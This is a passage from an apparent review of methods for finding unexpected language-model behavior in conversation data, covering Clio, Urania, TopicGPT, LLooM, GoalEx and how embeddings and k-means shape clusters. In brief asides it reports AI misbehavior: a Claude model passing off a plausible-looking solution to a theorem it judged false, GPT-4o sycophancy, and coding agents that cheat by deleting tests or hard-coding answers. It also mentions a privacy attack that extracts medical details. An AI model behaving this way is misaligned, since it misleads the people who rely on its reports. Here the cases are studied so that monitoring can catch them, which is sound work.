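- The describer has instructions to leave private information out of the names and descriptions.
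- A model audits the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage for a sample of 5,000 conversations. A language model scored the text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and they counted scores of 1 and 2 as private. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or below. In a separate check on 1,237 examples, the scoring model was right 98% of the time. But the measurement and the final audit both rely on a language model to identify private information, so both could miss a type of detail that such models overlook.

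In 2026, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters. According to Anthropic, they failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker could extract medical details from synthetic chats in up to 65% of cases. The paper disputes that the Imperial audit rules out such attacks.

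Minimum cluster sizes can hide unexpected behaviors that are rare. Suppose Clio analyzes a million conversations and discards any cluster with fewer than 50. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times, so Clio will discard its cluster even if the embedding places those ten conversations side by side and the description is perfect. If all ten came from a single account, the minimum number of accounts per cluster would also exclude them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

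Anthropic has since started merging some clusters that are too small to release into larger ones. Their conversations then count toward the larger cluster, but its name might not describe them. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, in response to the link with the open-source project. This would protect users better but hide more of the uncommon behavior.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the size limits and the audit, but restricts the results to a few authorized staff, who can trace them to individual accounts. A small cluster can therefore be visible to Anthropic's safety team but missing from any results outsiders receive. Even the safety team can't rely on clustering to find a single conversation, because it will usually be placed in a larger group on the same subject.

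### Formal guarantees and their price

Clio's protections depend on how well language models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, x a set of conversations, and x′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

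Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε is close to 0, e^ε is close to 1, and the published result would have been almost as likely without any given conversation. δ allows a small additional difference in probability. When both are small, no procedure that meets the definition can reliably report a behavior that occurs in only one conversation, because its output would reveal whether that conversation was in the data.

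*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, applies differential privacy to summaries of conversations. It embeds the conversations much as Clio does, but clusters them with a version of k-means that adds noise and releases only the cluster centers. It assigns each conversation to the nearest center, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, which had about 200 entries in the private versions. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. The model that describes each cluster sees only these keywords, so it can't leak a detail from a conversation.

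As with Domino's list of phrases, a description can't mention a behavior that no keyword fits, except by a lucky guess. Liu and colleagues can build the keyword list from the conversations, but a candidate keyword has to occur often enough to be kept after noise is added again.

The Urania paper tests the system on a public collection of chats and measures how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appear in Urania's summaries. It also has a language model choose between the private and the non-private summary of a conversation.

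| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered | Private summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 0.907 | not reported |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 | 64% |

At the highest privacy setting, more than nine in ten topics were missing, and the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. The judge still chose the private summaries in most cases. It was given one conversation and its two summaries at a time, so it could not detect that whole topics had disappeared. When it scored the summaries separately, both versions averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

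Raising privacy slightly, from the "very low" to the "low" setting, reduced the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation. They can't tell from their evaluation which types are missing, which an analyst looking for unusual behavior would want to know.

The labels for the settings are also relative. The ε values add up, and with another 1 for the cluster sizes, the "high" setting comes to 4. At that setting, one conversation can make an outcome up to about 55 times as likely (e⁴ ≈ 55), not counting the ε for building the keyword list. The "very low" setting comes to 16, which raises the limit to nearly nine million times. These are worst-case limits, and actual leaks may be much smaller. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for a user who has had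 many.

Google has since applied Urania to its own users' data in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which studies how people generate and edit images. *SHIP* (2026) addresses another limit of earlier private methods, which mostly handle one attribute at a time. With those methods, an analyst might learn how common each language and each task is, but not that one task is unusually common in one language.

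### How laboratories have used it since

Anthropic later applied this kind of analysis to values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy of values from real conversations, whereas Clio's original hierarchy consisted mostly of tasks. Studying values is closer to studying a model's behavior, but it requires more interpretation. Readers may well disagree about which value a reply expresses, even though they will usually agree that a user wanted help with a spreadsheet.

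The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on its tests of that model, has a section on values in the wild and another on the model's behavior during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. Taucher (2025) copied one of the examples into *System card*, a thread on a forum for users of the proof software Lean. In that example, Claude concluded in its scratchpad that the theorem it was working on could not be true, then produced a solution that looked reasonable on the surface. Developers want to find this sort of behavior, but a single self-reported example does not show how common it is.

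Clusters can also supply material for planned tests. According to notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, Anthropic used Clio to find groups of conversations in which earlier models had shown negative, neutral or positive emotion, then used these groups as starting points for simulated conversations with the new model. Clusters of real use also informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's preferences. A set of prompts built this way includes requests that a test author might not have thought of, although the author still decides what to measure in the replies.

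OpenAI has described ways to search real conversations that begin with a judge reading them instead of with clustering. In one, reasoning models study how users react, on the assumption that people show in some way when a reply hasn't helped them. OpenAI reports that this reveals misbehavior in unusual situations that its tests may not cover, even when users don't know that something is wrong. Reactions might be less useful for detecting flattery, since the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its launch seemed to like it.

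OpenAI has also removed the original replies from anonymized ChatGPT conversations, had unreleased models write new ones, and run automated monitors on the new replies. This approach can reveal a problem before a model launches. *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production*, a news article, calls a habit named "calculator hacking" the most striking discovery. However, the monitors look for signs of deception, manipulation or misalignment, so they could easily miss harmless oddities.

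Outsiders have also begun to use Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The Oxford group found that users were more intellectually engaged in conversations where Claude was eccentric. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time, although these results rely on Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

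The Stanford result is surprising, but it answers a question the researchers had chosen in advance. The wording of such questions matters a great deal because Claude answers every question about every conversation. Anthropic warns that if the model is asked for a criticism of Claude's conduct, it will produce one even when Claude behaved well, making problems look far more common in the clusters than they are. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit option to report nothing notable.

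The describer can make this worse. Clio's instructions slightly favor clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude also tends to name problems when asked to characterize a conversation. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy". An analyst who reads the second label might think Clio had found sycophancy like GPT-4o's, when Claude had only agreed with people who were right.

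Counts from open-ended clusters are unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and slight differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one behavior among several clusters. Each conversation also goes into a single cluster, although roughly 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what those categories contain.

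Researchers usually check a doubtful label by reading some of the conversations behind it, but Clio's privacy rules forbid this. The pilot's researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all of the Oxford group's results for one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

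## Letting a language model propose the topics and concepts

Clio groups conversations before naming the groups, so it may never name a behavior whose examples the embedding spreads over many clusters. Other systems have a language model read some of the texts and propose categories, then have a model check which texts fit each category. These systems grew out of topic modeling, an older family of methods for finding what a large collection of documents is about.

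### What a list of words can express

A classical topic model returns weighted lists of words. The standard example is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues published in 2003. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. Words that often occur in the same documents get high probabilities in the same topic. If a topic's most probable words are "flour", "oven" and "dough", a person can label it "baking".

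Often the list of leading words is less helpful. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an article about a classical music festival in a Chicago park. LDA put it under a topic whose leading words were "city", "building", "area", "new" and "park".

Word lists work even less well for behavior, because a model can express the same behavior in different words. It can flatter a user with "what a sharp question" or "you clearly have an eye for this", which share no words, and hedging is just as varied. A search for telltale words can miss refusals for the same reason.

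*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) clusters documents by their embeddings instead of their shared words, so a cluster can contain texts with different wording. It still describes each cluster with a list of words, chosen because they are more typical of that cluster than of the others. Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, ran BERTopic on 496 social media posts about feminism and got topics such as "women, attention, know, females". BERTopic left 44% of the posts without a topic because its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions and doesn't have to place every text in one.

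### Growing a list of topics

Pham and colleagues' system, TopicGPT, replaces the word lists with short labels and one-sentence descriptions. It starts with two example topics written by a person. GPT-4 then reads a sample of the documents one at a time, along with the current list of topics. If a topic on the list fits the document, GPT-4 assigns it. Otherwise it adds a new topic to the list.

The resulting list usually contains near-duplicates. A program finds pairs of topics with similar embeddings, and GPT-4 merges those that mean almost the same thing. The program also drops topics that came up only a few times. Finally, a cheaper model assigns every document to a topic on the list and quotes a passage to support its choice. If the model assigns a chatbot's reply to "flattery", for example, a person can use the quotation to check whether the chatbot praised the user or only agreed. The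 quotations don't help people find flattering replies that the model assigned to other topics.

Rare topics can disappear when documents are sampled or when infrequent topics are removed from the list. Pham and colleagues sampled 1,100 of about 14,000 Wikipedia articles, so they were very unlikely to miss a topic covering 1% of the collection. But a sample of that size would miss a behavior that occurs in one reply in 10,000 about nine times in ten. In a collection of 32,661 summaries of bills from the US Congress, people had labeled 23 as "Culture", and Pham and colleagues report that TopicGPT lost this topic when it refined the list. A random sample of 1,000 bills contains fewer than one of the 23 on average, so GPT-4 could easily have missed the topic from the start, and a threshold of ten occurrences was almost certain to remove it.

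### Concepts with an inclusion test

LLooM, the system by Lam and colleagues, combines clustering with proposals from a language model. Each concept it produces has a name and an inclusion test, a question used to decide whether a text belongs. For the posts about feminism, one concept was "Criticism of feminism", with the test "Does the text example criticize feminism?" Each of LLooM's steps can lose information.

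| Step | What happens | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A model copies relevant quotations from each text | Anything outside the quotations |
| Summarize | A model condenses them into two to four points of five to eight words | Tone and wording, unless they are the main point |
| Cluster | A program pools the points from all texts and groups them by embedding | Points that resemble too few others |
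| Synthesize | GPT-4 looks for patterns in each cluster and writes a name and a test for each | Patterns less striking than the ones it picks |
| Score | A model applies every test to every text | Texts that the model misjudges |
| Loop | Texts that no concept covers go through the process again | Unnamed features of texts that some concept already covers |

Pooling the points solves a problem from sorting the twelve replies. A reply that opens with a compliment and then offers a table can contribute one point about each, and the two points can end up in different clusters. GPT-4 is also instructed to look for patterns among some of the examples in a cluster, not necessarily all of them, because a label that fits every text in a messy cluster is likely to be vague.

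With an inclusion test, unlike a cluster name, an analyst can score texts that weren't used to form the concept, or reword the test and score everything again. Scoring accounted for four fifths of the cost of a run, which averaged $1.44 for about 200 texts.

To find what the first pass missed, the loop sends back the texts that match no concept and those that match only generic ones, which Lam and colleagues define as concepts that fit at least half of the texts. Without this rule, a concept such as "answers the user's question" would cover nearly every reply and leave little to reexamine. But a narrower concept can still hide a behavior, because a reply leaves the loop once it matches one such concept. If "gives travel advice" fits a fifth of the replies, for example, LLooM would count a flattering reply about Lisbon as covered and not return to it, even if no concept mentions flattery.

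### Choosing descriptions that cover the data

*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) introduces GoalEx, a system that clusters texts by descriptions instead of embeddings. The user states a goal, such as "cluster based on sentiment". A language model reads samples of the texts and proposes 30 to 50 descriptions related to the goal. A second model decides whether each description is true of each text. An optimization program then selects a fixed number of descriptions, K, so that each text fits exactly one of them, as nearly as possible.

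Let m be the number of selected descriptions that fit a text. The text adds to the total loss as follows:

- 1 if m = 0, because the selection misses the text
- 0 if m = 1
- λ × (m − 1) if m is greater than 1, because descriptions overlap on the text

The user sets λ, the penalty for overlap. Wang and colleagues mostly used 0.5, so a text that no description covers adds twice as much to the loss as a text covered by two. The program looks for the K descriptions with the lowest total loss.

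An invented example with six replies and four proposed descriptions shows what this rewards.

| Reply | A: opens with a compliment | B: offers a table | C: asks a question back | D: gives practical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no |

With K = 2 and λ = 0.5, there are six possible selections:

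| Selection | Replies missed | Replies with two descriptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and D | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program picks C and D, which divide the replies perfectly into those that ask a question back and those that give practical advice. The result leaves out the compliments and the tables, although the model proposed both. With K = 3, the best selection is A, B and C, with a loss of 0.5 for the one reply that has both a compliment and a table. The developer would learn about the compliments only by asking for three groups instead of two.

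This rule tends to leave out habits that cut across other categories. Suppose ten replies out of 10,000 mention goblins, and the other selected descriptions already cover all ten. Selecting "mentions goblins" would cover no new replies and add a penalty of 5 for overlap. Pham and colleagues make the related criticism that GoalEx may drop topics that often appear together but differ in meaning. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the method could be better at discovering minority clusters. An analyst can avoid this problem by reading the full list of proposals before the program selects from it.

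### Agreement with people and between runs

Researchers have often graded topic models by coherence scores, which measure how strongly a topic's leading words go together, usually by how often they occur near each other. Lam and colleagues cite work by Alexander Hoyle and others from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that automated scores may differ greatly from human judgments of topic quality. One likely reason is that words can go together without being informative. An expert who examined BERTopic's topics for papers from a conference on user interfaces found clusters built on words like "user" and "interface" unhelpful, since nearly all the papers are about users and interfaces. Coherence scores also don't test whether the documents assigned to a topic belong there.

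Pham and colleagues instead compared the topics with categories that people had assigned. Their main score pairs each human category with the group of documents that fits it best, then combines the share of the group that belongs to the category with the share of the category that the group contains. A perfect match scores 1. On Wikipedia articles, TopicGPT scored 0.74, LDA 0.64 and BERTopic 0.58. On the bills, they scored 0.57, 0.52 and 0.39. BERTopic's topics matched the human categories less closely than those of the much older LDA, although Grootendorst had reported that BERTopic produced coherent topics and was competitive on a variety of benchmarks.

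The Wikipedia result may overstate how well language models recover topics, because the articles and their labels could have been in the training data. Lam and colleagues compared LLooM with simply giving GPT-4 Turbo the documents and asking for concepts. On Wikipedia, both recovered about 80% of the human topics. On the bills, whose labels are less likely to have been in the training data, LLooM recovered 74% and GPT-4 Turbo alone recovered 56%.

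Asking a model directly also tends to produce broad concepts. Lam and colleagues had GPT-4 write short paragraphs about politics, each with one to four sentences on a specific subject such as health insurance. The 40 subjects fell into ten broad areas such as healthcare. GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly, and LLooM both recovered 98% of the broad areas, but LLooM found 71% of the specific subjects and GPT-4 Turbo found 55%. A developer could have guessed a broad category like "gives advice", so the difference in specific subjects matters more for finding unexpected behavior. Breaking the texts into points and clustering them, as LLooM does, seems to help, though LLooM still missed more than a quarter of the subjects.

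Pham and colleagues also tested how much TopicGPT's results change when its inputs do. These are the figures for the bills, with the agreement scores described above:

| Change | Number of topics | Agreement with human categories | Agreement with the default run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default run) | 79 | 0.57 | |
| Same settings, run again | 79 | not reported | 0.95 |
| A different sample of bills | 73 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
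| The same sample in a different order | 118 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Five example topics instead of two | 123 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Prompts written for Wikipedia | 147 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Pham and colleagues call this stable, and the agreement scores support them, since repeated runs of LDA agreed with each other at only 0.64. But just shuffling the documents raised the number of topics by half. The agreement score depends mainly on where most documents go, so dozens of small topics can appear or vanish without changing it much. Someone looking for unexpected behavior cares about those small topics, so it would help to run the process several times and read every list.

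Human evaluations generally favored the newer methods, but annotators varied widely in strictness. Three annotators compared TopicGPT's refined Wikipedia topics with the human ones and marked those that were too broad, too narrow, repeated or missing. All three found fewer faults than in LDA's topics, but one counted 9% of TopicGPT's topics as faulty and another counted 59%. For GoalEx, crowd workers saw a text and two descriptions, one from the text's own cluster and one from another cluster. They picked the right one 80% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With word lists instead of descriptions, they were right 71% of the time for an embedding method and 56% for LDA.

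Lam and colleagues had two researchers reanalyze data that they had already published on. One rated 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts helpful, and 5 of BERTopic's 8 topics. The other rated all 16 of LLooM's concepts helpful, and 8 of BERTopic's 12 topics. The first researcher, who studied hostility between parties in political posts, also learned something unexpected from data they knew well. A concept called "Political Party Positions" was common in the most hostile posts and revealed a pattern of attacks on the other party's stances. But this finding comes from a single session, and Lam and colleagues had co-written the papers that the two datasets came from.

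Coverage, the share of texts that fit at least one category, is harder to interpret because broad descriptions can easily cover most texts, as the example with six replies showed. On average over four datasets, LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the texts and BERTopic's topics covered 78%. GoalEx's descriptions covered 66% on a different set of problems. Wang and colleagues argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into a group where it doesn't belong. The leftover texts are also worth checking for unusual behavior, which is the idea behind LLooM's loop. Lam and colleagues ran only one pass in their comparison with BERTopic on these datasets, so the 93% doesn't show how much the loop adds.

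Even a good concept can give a misleading count of matching texts. LLooM's scores agreed with human labels about as well as the human labelers agreed with each other, but people agreed with only 70% of the matches LLooM made between texts and concepts.

A language model can miss categories that experts find. Specialists in suicide prevention found 24 categories in more than 16,000 online answers to the question of what had helped formerly suicidal people through their worst times, and TopicGPT produced 14. Other experts judged that TopicGPT missed 48% of the specialists' categories, while a version of LDA that users can steer with starting words missed 57%. One of the specialists' categories was spite, the wish to prove people wrong, which a reader might not expect. People found it by working through word lists from LDA, and nothing on TopicGPT's list resembles it.

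### From documents to model outputs

These systems were built for articles, bills and social media posts, but the same steps work on text that a model has written. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses these steps to study what a model would have written if something about it or its prompt had been different. In one experiment, GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, completed short biographies. The researchers then altered its internal activations so that biographies of men would resemble biographies of women. An earlier method works out the altered model's version of a given biography by reusing the random choices behind each word. In one case, this turned a journalist into a lawyer. Pona and colleagues wanted to keep the broad meaning and let the words vary, so they needed categories of meaning.

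The researchers first sampled completions from the original and the altered model, pooled them, and had GPT-4o mini list topics that divide up the whole set. GPT-4o mini then received each completion separately and chose the topic that fit best. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to the topics, and added an "Other" category for completions outside the list. With these categories, the topic changed in 12% of cases, compared with 38% for the earlier method. When a classifier trained on a fixed list of professions supplied the categories, the figures were 4% and 40%.

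These results show that categories proposed by a model can be useful in a larger analysis, but not that GPT-4o mini found the best categories or any unexpected ones. The prompt asks for topics that divide up the set, so each completion has one main topic, and GPT-4o mini would probably not list a behavior that appears in every completion.

Wang and colleagues came closer to cataloging a model's failures when they used GoalEx to categorize the errors described in people's comments on a language model's summaries. One category contained comments asking for omitted details. GoalEx then divided each category with more than 20 comments into finer ones, producing a tree of error types. People had already found these errors, and GoalEx only organized them. GoalEx's trees also had faults. In a tree built from arguments against spanking children, one category appeared on two levels, and another category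 was about the use of rhetorical questions, which is not a type of argument.

*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures of omission. One task is to find what human reviews of a scientific paper contain but a language model's review misses. A model first lists the noteworthy points in each text, called signals. It does this seven times, and the program keeps only signals that recur often enough. The model then checks every text for every signal. Further training rewards the model for reporting signals that would improve a decision beyond what the existing recommendation allows. This should produce a list of consequential omissions, but the model would earn no reward for reporting a strange habit that doesn't affect the decision.

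Qwen3-8B, the proposing model in this work, is small enough to run without a commercial service. In 2023, Pham and colleagues found that only GPT-4 could generate usable topics. Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced 1,418 topics, most of them too specific to be useful.

### How seeds and goals steer the result

All three systems let the user influence what the model proposes. TopicGPT takes example topics, GoalEx takes a goal, and LLooM accepts a seed, which is a phrase such as "displays of emotion". LLooM inserts the seed into the instructions for summarizing texts and proposing concepts.

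Such guidance can help find features that clustering on embeddings tends to miss. Wang and colleagues generated 1,024 texts that varied independently in topic, language and writing style, then tried to recover each grouping. When asked to group by language, GoalEx scored 97 out of 100, compared with 27 for random assignment. A competing method that adapts its embeddings to an instruction scored 25, because it kept grouping by topic. A developer could similarly give LLooM the seed "how the assistant treats the user". Its summary of a reply about Lisbon might then include the compliment as well as the weather.

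GoalEx was much worse at grouping texts by style. It scored 31, barely better than chance, and 45 with stronger models. For the poems, it proposed a style of "incorporating foreign language", apparently confusing style with the language of the texts. Wang and colleagues expected better models to improve such results, and models have improved a lot since 2023. But style is the closest of the three groupings to a chatbot's manner, and these tests give little reason to assume that a method that sorts texts well by subject will also sort them well by behavior.

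Examples in the prompt affect how specific the proposed categories are, even when they are meant only to show the format. When Pham and colleagues used "Music" and "Performing Arts" as example subtopics, GPT-4 divided engineering into branches such as electrical engineering. When the examples were "Albums" and "Songs", it proposed "Road & Highway Systems" and "Microwave Technology". Similarly, a developer who gives "opens with a compliment" as an example will probably get narrower behaviors than one who gives "flattery" and "refusal".

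A seed that names a suspected problem, such as "signs of sycophancy", slants the summaries just as asking Claude to criticize every conversation does, and the model that proposes concepts sees only those summaries. A list of concepts can also influence the person who reads it. The researcher who found the attacks on the other party's stances worried that LLooM's initial categories might affect their own judgment.

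A broad seed allows more unexpected concepts than a narrow one, but it still excludes concepts unrelated to it. Someone who asks for tones of voice may find one they hadn't thought of, but would miss an agent's habit of editing tests instead of code. Running the same texts with several unrelated seeds, and once with none, makes it easier to see which concepts depend on the wording of the request.

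## How the embedding and the number of clusters decide what appears

Clustering embeddings doesn't require an analyst to supply a seed phrase or a goal, but other choices still affect the result. The embedding model determines which texts lie close together, and the clustering algorithm and its settings determine how those texts are divided into groups. As a result, even a common behavior may not get its own cluster.

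### Clusters follow the largest differences

Picture four replies as points on a map, where the first coordinate stands for topic and the second for behavior.

| Reply | Topic | Behavior | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooking | Answers plainly | (0, 0) |
| B | Cooking | Opens with a compliment | (0, 2) |
| C | Travel | Answers plainly | (10, 0) |
| D | Travel | Opens with a compliment | (10, 2) |

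The topics lie 10 units apart and the behaviors only 2. K-means gives each cluster a center, the average position of its members, and tries to minimize the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centers. Two clusters could divide the replies like this:

| Split | Centers | Squared distance for each reply | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By topic: A and B, C and D | (0, 1) and (10, 1) | 1 | 4 |
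| By behavior: A and C, B and D | (5, 0) and (5, 2) | 25 | 100 |

Splitting the replies by topic gives a much lower clustering error than splitting them by whether they open with a compliment, so the describer would receive one cluster about cooking and another about travel. Half the replies in each cluster open with a compliment, so neither cluster isolates that behavior. The replies would split by compliment instead only if the embedding stretched the behavior axis more than fivefold.

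With four clusters, each reply gets its own cluster, so the distance within every cluster is 0. Compliments are now separate from plain answers, but they are split across two clusters, one for each topic. With 20 topics they would be split across 20 clusters, and a describer that sees one cluster at a time might name every cluster after its topic.

The result also depends on the starting centers, which k-means often picks at random from the data points. The algorithm assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If it starts with A and B as centers, C joins A, D joins B, and it stops at the split by behavior, although the total squared distance from points to their centers is 25 times as large as in the other split. Two of the six possible starting pairs lead to the split by behavior. A common precaution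 is to run k-means from several sets of starting centers and keep the result with the smallest total, which here would discard the split the developer wanted.

Real embeddings also tend to separate topics more than styles. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* with two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines* reports many different events in one terse style. They embedded 73 texts from each book, in French and in English translation, with 12 models. Fénéon's texts on many topics were more spread out than Queneau's texts in many styles with 9 of the 12 models for French and 11 for English.

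GPT-4o also rewrote the bus stories in Fénéon's style. In six of the models, the English rewrites were significantly more spread out than the originals, although one would expect a shared style to bring them closer together. The collection was small, and literary style is only a rough proxy for a chatbot's habits, but the results give little reason to expect embedding distance to reliably reflect a change in how something is written.

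Shared vocabulary can also hide a distinction that matters to specialists. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) had six experts arrange Danish statements about policy problems, 20 at a time, with similar ones close together, and compared the arrangements with 32 embedding models. The experts placed a complaint about central regulation closer to one about slow revisions of the Budget Law than to one about social inequality, because the Budget Law is a form of central regulation. The best model placed the regulation complaint closer to the one about social inequality. It also put deliberate manipulation with AI, biased systems and the difficulty of checking AI-generated claims close together, although the experts saw them as three different problems. The reverse could happen with coding agents. Deleting a failing test and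 hard-coding the expected answer are both ways of cheating, but an embedding might separate them because the code looks quite different.

### Ways to make behavior count for more

One remedy is to summarize the replies before embedding them, as Clio and Hodoscope do. If each summary covers only how the reply treats the user, A and C get the same embedding, and so do B and D. K-means can then easily separate the compliments. But as with Clio's facets, it can't find anything the summaries leave out, such as a new habit of offering tables.

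Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text. INSTRUCTOR, one of the early ones, was trained on 330 tasks with general descriptions. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) tested it on searching for texts that match a query from a given perspective, and found that it still favored some perspectives over others. InBedder, from *Answer is All You Need* (2024), treats the instruction as a question about the text and bases the embedding on the answer, so an analyst can cluster the same texts several times with different questions. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) introduced GSTransform, which adapts existing embeddings to an instruction. Its tests included grouping texts by topic, place, language, intent and emotion.

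In the four-point example, a perfect model of this kind would shrink the topic axis and stretch the behavior axis when instructed to. Rystrøm's team found a much weaker effect. They tried five instructions, each in a generic version and a version that mentioned the dataset. The best raised a model's agreement with the experts by 0.08 over the default instruction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The best models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, by 0.16 to 0.27 depending on the dataset. Mentioning the dataset helped some models and hurt others. Instructions may work better for a simpler attribute such as language, but a developer can't assume that "group these by behavior" will make the embedding reflect behavior.

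A developer who controls the prompts can remove the topic by subtracting the average embedding of the replies to each prompt. Suppose A and B answer the same cooking question, and C and D the same travel question. The average of A and B is (0, 1), and the average of C and D is (10, 1). Subtracting these averages moves A and C to (0, −1) and B and D to (0, 1). The sum of squared distances to the cluster averages is now 0 if the replies are split by behavior and 4 if they are split by topic. Kempf and colleagues do something similar with text by embedding a list of the differences between two replies.

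This requires at least two replies to each prompt, which real conversations rarely have. It also removes anything the replies to a prompt share, such as a compliment at the start of both cooking replies.

Even with a single prompt, the replies can differ in several ways. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B and clustered them by mechanism as well as meaning. Each answer has an ordinary embedding for its meaning. A second list of numbers records how strongly each of many internal features, active while the model read the question, pushed it toward the words of that answer. The method looks for the clusters that minimize

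H + β × [γ × D(meaning) + (1 − γ) × D(mechanism)]

Here H is a penalty that grows with the number of clusters and the evenness of their sizes. Each D is the average distance between the answers and their cluster's center, γ is the weight of meaning relative to mechanism, and β sets the granularity. A higher β makes distance more expensive, so the method creates more clusters. For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", the same 500 answers produced three different results:

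| β | Clusters | What separated them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | Solo artist with the song title in bold; band with added details; minimal formatting |
| 0.75 | 5 | The band cluster split into answers that listed a group's members and answers that described its genre |
| 1.0 | 9 | Finer differences, such as the names of groups against the full names of solo singers |

The coarsest setting produced three clusters, which grouped the outputs by format and style. The names of the singers the model invented varied widely within each cluster. These clusters would be well suited to investigating the use of bold type, but would give a developer little help with factual errors.

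Cho and colleagues report that their method gave the lowest combined distance in 94% of comparisons with k-means, but the comparison favors their method, which minimizes this distance while k-means does not. Their intervention test is more informative. They took the most typical answer in each cluster, found the five or ten features that contributed most to it, and strengthened or weakened them. The strength of the intervention correlated with the shift in the model's preference toward that cluster's answers. The correlation was 0.20 to 0.39, depending on the settings, and close to zero for clusters formed by meaning alone.

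The correlations are modest, but they suggest that grouping by meaning alone can mix answers that the model produces in different ways. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. A related approach clusters only on chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

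### What each algorithm does with a small group

K-means is one of several ways to cluster texts. Hierarchical clustering starts with every text in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest, which produces a tree that the analyst can cut at any level. HDBSCAN, which BERTopic uses, clusters only the texts in dense regions.

| Algorithm | What happens to a small group | What happens to an outlier |
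|---|---|---|
| K-means | Usually joins a larger neighbor unless it lies far away | Joins the nearest cluster and pulls its center, or takes up a whole cluster |
| Hierarchical | Appears low in the tree, then merges into something larger | Often stays alone until late in the merging |
| HDBSCAN | Gets a cluster only if it is dense and reaches the minimum size | Usually remains unassigned |

Some arithmetic shows why small groups lose out in k-means. Splitting a cluster into parts with a and b members, whose centers lie a distance d apart, lowers the cost by

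a × b / (a + b) × d²

In a cluster of 100 texts, separating a group of 5 reduces the total squared distance between texts and their cluster centers by 4.75 × d², where d is the distance between the centers of the two resulting groups. Dividing the cluster into halves reduces it by 25 × d². Separating the small group therefore gives the larger reduction only if its center is more than about 2.3 times as far from the center of the rest as the halves' centers are from each other. Ward's method, a common form of hierarchical clustering, uses the same formula to decide which clusters to merge, so it merges small groups into larger ones early. The analyst can still find the small groups lower in the tree. However, the tree is built by comparing pairs of texts, and a million conversations form about 500 billion pairs.

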